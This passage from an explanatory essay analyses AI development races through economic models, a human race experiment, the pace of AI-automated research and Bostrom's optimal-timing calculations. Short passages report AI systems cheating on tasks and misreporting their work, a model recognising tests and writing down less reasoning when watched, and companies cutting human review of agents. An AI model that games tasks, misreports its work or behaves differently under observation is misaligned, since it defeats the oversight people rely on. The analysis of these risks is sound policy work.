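| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if each lab already has to count all the hazard it adds. The order matters because the contest and the labs' failure to count that hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither has a share of the gap that belongs to it alone. Gan averages the two figures to 65%. If he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

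The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and sets the contest's strength to match, so the contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from that assumption. The exercise does show that impatience and shared hazard alone would not make labs race this fast if they understood the danger and cared only about the payoffs in the model. A real lab might also race because it thinks the danger is small. The common rule's 69 months isn't a recommendation, because the calculation ignores what customers and patients would lose by waiting.

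Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit speed, so every lab in the model gains as much from hurrying as it did before. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing labs would respond by moving 75% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Gan stresses how much the Accord leaves undone, but a 21-point cut would still be a very good result for some audits. However, the audits may not increase safety work by nearly that much.

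One lab can also reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan's result is less dependable, because a small slowdown by one lab can make its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they stand to lose.

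### When rivals can hold back together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm in their model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is below full speed. A disaster can strike only while the leader is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

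Pacing here means that the firms advance no faster than the threshold. Whether they can keep to it depends on the hazard they would face if they both raced ahead from the threshold:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

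In the middle range, the firms' difficulty is mostly trust, because each will hold back if it expects the other to and will race otherwise. One worked example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the middle range between 0.5 and 1, and sets the hazard at 0.9. Two firms that start level at the threshold would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

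Firms in this model race only when the hazard is low enough, but they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A risk that is low by that standard could be intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms also count some of the losses to society, if safety research moves faster, or if firms are more patient.

The timing of restraint also matters. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth, and the danger continues throughout because a pause does not remove existing models. Even firms that would have held back at the threshold may then prefer to race, so two companies that delay an agreement until the danger is obvious may no longer want one.

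Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm that puts safety first advances at half of full speed, and a new model stays inside the company for six months before outsiders see it. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. The rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough, at least when the hazard has a low enough ceiling. One suggested remedy is embedded evaluators, since an outsider who can see internal models shortens the delay.

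Armstrong and his co-authors found that more information makes the race more dangerous. The two papers seem to disagree because they are about different uses of information. In the 2013 model, the teams choose once, and teams that know the gap can judge how much safety to give up. In the 2026 model, the firms keep watching each other and can respond when they learn of a breach. A published ranking of models by ability may well intensify a race, while an inspector who confirms that nobody is secretly training a much stronger model should ease it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that transparency reduces risk on any view of AI is right about inspectors but perhaps less so about rankings.

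### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a technology race, whereas models describe how rational players would behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

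Choosing Unsafe always earned a player more in that round than choosing Safe. An Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 units, while the Safe player earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. These sums were much smaller than the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever had gone furthest by the end and was split in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

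In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe end with 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe end with about 7 each on average, because setbacks wipe out most of what they win. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe opponent takes the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, so there is a real temptation to cheat. With the 10% maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 units, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

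From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The figure was 64% with the 10% maximum and 56% with each of the higher maximums. The results did not support either prediction the researchers had made beforehand: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices.

The other player's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The researchers give no overall percentage for how often players who were behind chose Unsafe, but a chart shows them choosing it more often than players who were ahead. The regressions provide weaker evidence for this than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the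 effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also came to both findings after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the findings.

The experiment is quite limited as evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the game poorly represents a disaster that affects everyone. The participants were also strangers playing for a few pounds, whereas a company has a board, lawyers, a reputation and employees who may resign. The experiment does make it more plausible that people match a rival's carelessness even when they could suffer the consequences themselves, but it doesn't show how often a company would.

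### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that one team takes everything. The AI market in 2026 looks different, with several companies within a few months of each other and customers who can switch. Gan allows for this with a model in which a head start helps but does not guarantee the prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. If a head start counts for half as much, the labs put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%.

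Firms can race even without a single grand prize, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more when they are ahead, and that is enough to keep them racing when the hazard is low. Beliefs about the prize also matter more than the real prize. Executives who expect recursive self-improvement to turn a three-month lead into a permanent one will race for it, even if they are wrong. States may face the same pressure. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, models governments that accelerate despite admitting that AGI could bring catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear a race to the bottom between the United States and China.

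A second assumption is that safety work slows development. Some of it does, such as a month of testing before release or experiments that use chips needed for other work. But work that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company has reason to do it even without competitors. The models of competition therefore apply best to precautions that take time and bring no commercial benefit. These could include checks for whether an AI is hiding its aims, if it serves customers well in the meantime. Two companies could therefore spend heavily on safety and still compete by cutting the precautions that matter most for preventing loss of control.

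The third assumption is that disaster strikes everybody. This fits human extinction, but it fits a data leak or a faulty product less well, because the company responsible bears more of the harm. In Gan's model, a lab that counts all the hazard its research adds, instead of only a third, cuts its research share from 50% to 3%. The risk falls from 75% to 33% even though the contest continues. This suggests that making companies pay for the danger they create could help a great deal, provided they survive the disaster and can pay.

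The assumption can also be too favorable to companies. Gan counts only what the labs would lose in a catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. Most of the people who would suffer own no part of any AI company, so even a firm that weighs its own losses perfectly will take more risk than they would want.

Two of the models also leave out an important motive for racing, the belief that a rival would be more careless. All of Gan's labs put the same share of compute into safety, and one safety threshold applies to both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Real developers do cite this motive. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safer practice pushes others to match it. If the leader really is safer, its speed may reduce the danger. But every developer can believe that it is the safer one, and then the belief makes all of them go faster.

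### Customers who leave

The best reason to doubt the race to the bottom is that customers can punish the labs that join it. Gan's model excludes this effect, because revenue from customers during the takeoff period does not enter the labs' payoffs. With four or five labs, each puts 95% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for customers. A real company that did this would lose its income within the month. Gan accepts that service revenue could change the speed of the race and its costs and benefits.

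Customers can restrain a company if a scandal would drive enough of them away. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can release a model a month early by skipping a round of tests. The early release raises its chance of winning a $50 billion market by two percentage points, an expected gain of $1 billion. Skipping the tests also raises the chance of a scandal by ten points. If a scandal would drive away $4 billion in business, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company skips the tests. It would run them if a scandal would drive away $15 billion, because the expected loss would then be $1.5 billion.

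As with self-driving cars, customers can punish only the failures that they notice and can trace to a company. Business buyers may be better at this than the public, since a bank that loses money through a faulty agent knows which company supplied it. But the threat of punishment restrains companies less as the market becomes more valuable. If the market in the example were worth $500 billion, the company would skip the tests even if it expected the larger scandal.

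Customers care about some kinds of safety much more than others. They want a model that doesn't delete their files, but many are less keen on one that refuses requests or reports suspicious use, and a person who wants help with a weapon will prefer the company with the weakest safeguards. Competition for customers therefore gives companies a reason to weaken these safeguards. And if the danger comes from a model that a company is using internally to build its successor, that model has no customers yet who could leave.

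## What sets the pace when nobody steers it

Competition gives AI companies a reason to go fast. How fast they can go depends on how much compute they can buy and how quickly they find better ways to use it. AI systems do a growing share of the research into better methods, so progress could start to speed itself up.

### Money

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

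Part of this growth is self-reinforcing, because a better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on chips to build the next one. Companies don't have to wait for that revenue, because outside investors pay for most of what they spend (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The pace therefore depends on what investors expect from AI as well as on what customers buy, and development could slow if investors lose confidence, even if nobody intends it to.

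Spending can't grow at this rate for long. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year from an annual rate of $40 billion in autumn 2026, it would reach $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in 2029. If money were the only thing speeding up progress, progress would probably slow before the end of the decade.

### How research can speed itself up

Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year. Until recently, people made almost all of these improvements, but when AI makes them, each one can help produce the next.

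*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through the extreme case in which AI does all the research. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. If a company's AI researchers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles without any new spending. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Software progress speeds itself up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

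In symbols, software efficiency A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, and the line between growing and fading is r = 1.

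| | Loop grows (r = 1.39) | Loop holds steady (r = 1) | Loop fades (r = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by | 2.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First doubling of efficiency takes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 39 months |
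| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40 months | 12½ years |

The first column is Chan and colleagues' example, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The last column uses the same formula with λ lowered to 0.62. After nine doublings, the growing loop runs more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The fading loop runs at less than a tenth of its original speed.

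AI does all the research in the last column too, so full recursive self-improvement is not enough for an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even the growing loop can't grow forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

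### Which side of the line

The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean a growing loop. But the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with the number of chips held fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pre-training, and including them could raise r.

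These figures describe a future in which AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's partial loop can sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their argument has three steps:

1. Historically, research effort and software efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so doubling the effort roughly doubles the efficiency.
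2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore be enough to double research effort again. That works out at roughly 15% more research effort per point.

They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful, and the latest points may well have raised productivity more than the early ones.

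Faster staff don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose an experiment takes five days of coding and nine days of computer time. Coding five times as fast cuts the total from 14 days to 10, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Estimates vary widely on how fast staff would need to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has suggested roughly 40 times their normal speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight.

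The pace also depends on the kind of improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make AI cheaper to run from gains that let it do new tasks. A company that can run a million cheap AI researchers still has to wait for people if only people can do some necessary step. In the paper's model, either the growth of effective compute or the decline in the share of tasks that need a human limits progress, whichever is slower. Progress may speed up for a while and then settle at a constant rate.

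*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot in an orchard. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will strip them very quickly and leave the rest to people. This fits the results of an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gave six models a task from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. Starting near that point, with up to $10,000 each to spend, the AI models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Newer models may do better, and enthusiasts have worked on this contest for so long that few easy improvements are left.

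### How fast capability is growing

The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. AI was leading almost no research at the time, so AI-led research can't explain most of the speedup. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without AI rapidly accelerating its own development.

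METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's figures in The Decoder, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours in 2026. The horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The longest task in the test takes 30 hours, so the test can't distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

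Anthropic also tracks how much of the research AI does, on a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It collaborated closely with people or took a larger role in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully alone in any area.

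A rise from 1% to 26% in six months measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Anthropic compiles the index from internal records such as Slack messages and uses AI to help rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risks of that practice and the lack of a standard method. If Claude took over the easiest quarter of the research, the effect on speed could be modest.

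For most of 2026, there were good reasons to doubt that AI progress was accelerating. When Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* warned that a single data point might be a fluke. Ramez Naam converted the model's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive jump, although he used an AI model for the conversion and at least one value on his chart doesn't match the published figure. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5.

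Stronger evidence came on 5 November, when METR reported on its 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI's extra help.

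The difference from earlier readings comes partly from models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with only the released models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step on an otherwise steady trend, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included. Outsiders who judge the pace by product launches may therefore see an acceleration several months late.

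METR's finding has two serious weaknesses. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean that the best evidence on a question of public importance remains unpublished.

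Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may not be self-sustaining. Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout, but the condition is about what would happen without those additions. Also, a company that gives every researcher a good assistant speeds up once, and it speeds up again only if the next assistant is enough of an improvement.

The staff polls suggest that the gap may be closing. In October, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the new model is less than five ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, a doubling would exceed the 15% threshold. But the polls were informal, people put little effort into answering them, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. They also measure individual productivity, which overstates the gain in total research effort.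 Two of the researchers who worked on the threshold wrote in a METR note (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Brakes that nobody chose

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and new factories take years to build. The total computing capacity of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so developers can't all quadruple their compute every year. The shortage is easing faster for some uses than others. In November Epoch calculated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first measure grew faster because it also counts improvements in memory and in communication between chips. Scarce chips may therefore limit the training of larger models more than the use of AI agents as researchers.

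Those researchers need chips for experiments too. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if bigger models need proportionally bigger experiments, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. But chips would limit progress much less if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Existing research supports making some predictions this way, but nobody has settled how far the method works.

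Data centres also need electricity and land. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the likely limits on compute, and cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Probably few of the residents who object to a data centre are trying to set the pace of AI research.

Some research takes time. The ninth doubling in the growing loop above takes two weeks, while training a frontier model can take three months or more. To reach that speed, a company would have to improve an existing model repeatedly or learn to train new ones much faster. Otherwise the loop would stop accelerating well before the ninth doubling.

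The need for people to check AI's work also slows progress. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If people still read every line, they have about eight times as much to read per engineer. Checking is still necessary because current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

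A company can't get more chips at will, but it can move faster whenever it likes by having people review less of what its AI does or by letting AI do the reviewing. Anthropic already uses AI for much of its monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and automated monitors checked their actions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. No human team could read everything that 30,000 agents do, but because companies can cut human review so easily, competition can reduce it long before a power shortage slows development.

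### Forecasts of the pace

Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach roughly nine months of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months. If it went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach only five or six weeks.

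OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's November findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could prevent it. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion.

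Outside forecasters were more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked them how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. Those forecasts are now old, and most of the evidence since then points towards faster progress. The companies that make forecasts have the best information, but they also have a financial interest in sounding close to success.

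### Fast laboratories and slow offices

Most firms have changed far less than the models have. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would use it by early 2031, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

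One reason is that a model with a high benchmark score isn't necessarily reliable at work. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's real tasks. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on its index. Firms also have to reorganise work, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The economics blog Noahpinion argued in September that superhuman AI had arrived but the world remained much the same. Readers who doubt that superhuman AI has arrived may still agree that little has changed.

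So development can be fast while deployment across the economy is gradual, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The main exception is the AI companies themselves, which are skilled users and don't have to wait for customers. They can use a new model for their own research almost as soon as it exists, and much of that work is code that a computer can test within minutes. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, OpenAI's median researcher went from using almost no AI, measured by cost, in February 2026 to about $600 worth a day by late August. At 250 working days a year, that is $150,000 per researcher, far more than any survey of ordinary firms shows.

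Slow adoption can still hold the laboratories back. It limits their revenue, and so eventually the chips they can buy, although investors have been willing to cover the difference. It may also limit what their models can learn. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good only at the kinds of problems it has access to, and that most of the world's problems are slow and expensive to encounter because they arise outside the data centre. AI research may be unusually easy to learn, since agents can test a change and see at once whether it helped. A laboratory could then speed up its own work enormously while its models remained mediocre at running a hospital. Hospitals would avoid a sudden upheaval, but developers could still lose control of a model that lacked the skills to run one.

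## How much delay is worth having, and at which stage

If a very capable AI could cure most diseases, delaying it means that people it would have saved will die. Anyone who wants a delay therefore has to say how much safer each extra year makes the technology, and when that gain no longer justifies the deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much delay is worth having. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence isn't safe either. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work.

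### Now or never

His simplest model offers two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

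(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, for an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 she would have had otherwise.

The break-even risk of 97% is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life after the launch being better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 33% would rise to 67%, but the 97% would rise only to 98.6%.

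### Waiting while the risk falls

People could also launch later, after more safety work. Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by five percentage points. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year before the launch. Half of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway, so only about 1.25% of people die during the wait who would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year lowers it by just one point, while that share rises to about 2.25%, so it is time to launch.

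In symbols, m₀ is the annual death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which risk falls. If safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at p₀, the wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years. The formula gives these results:

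| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

Launching early makes sense when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Waiting a long time is better when the initial risk is high and progress is somewhere in between. In the 9.4-year case, about 21% of the people alive at the start die before the launch, and the rest face a 19% risk, but the average person's chance of reaching the long life still rises from 50% to 64%.

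Someone who cares less about the distant future should wait longer, because the centuries after a successful launch are worth less to her. If she discounts the future by 3% a year, her best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If she also expects life to be twice as good after the launch, it falls to 6.7 years.

The annual death rate of 2.5% in Bostrom's model is questionable. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's rate is more than three times as high because he spreads deaths evenly over time, when most of them come late in life. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. With a death rate of 0.76% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, the formula gives 6% as the risk at which to launch, instead of 19%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify a wait of 11 years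 instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be a good deal longer than Bostrom's results suggest.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work will probably advance fastest just after AGI is built. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards they can confine the real system, look for its failures and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast gains for about a year, slower ones for several years and very slow ones after that.

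Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI arrives with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Two months of work cut this to 15%, and another year cuts it to 7.5%, after which the risk falls by only 5% a year. By Bostrom's rule, the pause should last 14 months, and here the answer is the same whether the death rate is 2.5% or 0.76%. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the first stage so that the productive second stage begins sooner.

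Bostrom's advice to pause before deploying advanced AI ("slow to berth") is much better than his advice to develop it quickly ("swift to harbor"). Speeding up sacrifices some early safety work for a later pause that may never come. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, companies that would have held back early on may prefer to race once capability is far ahead of safety. Bostrom also notes that any company's lead is only a few months, and that a pause by the leader ends when a competitor catches up.

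The value of a pause also depends on the tests that people run during it. In another version of the model, the new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

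This assumes that a dangerous system fails more often. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a pass is weak evidence of safety, and more passes don't help much.

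Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Work may continue in secret, or in military programmes that the rules exempt. Compliance paperwork may crowd out real safety work. A pause also means people live longer with dangerous AI that already exists, without the better AI that might defend them. The pause may also never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy.

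### Whose years count

Olle Häggström finds that last disclaimer too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and that policymakers may take the calculation as advice. He is appalled that, in the model, the best choice is sometimes to launch immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe. This happens if safety work achieves nothing, because launching is then the best choice at any risk below 97%.

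His main objection is to counting only people alive today. Bostrom anticipates this, saying that this perspective is one of several and worth examining on its own. In 2003 he showed that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce the risk of extinction.

The answer is very sensitive to this choice. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and each living person cares about humanity's survival as much as about 1,400 years of their own life. Adding that to Bostrom's formula lowers the highest risk that would justify launching today from 19% to 10%. If they care ten times as much, the figure is 2%. This leaves out other threats to humanity, which would give a reason to hurry. People can care that much without having a philosophical view about the far future. Many people who have never thought about the year 3000 would be horrified to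 learn that no one will be alive then.

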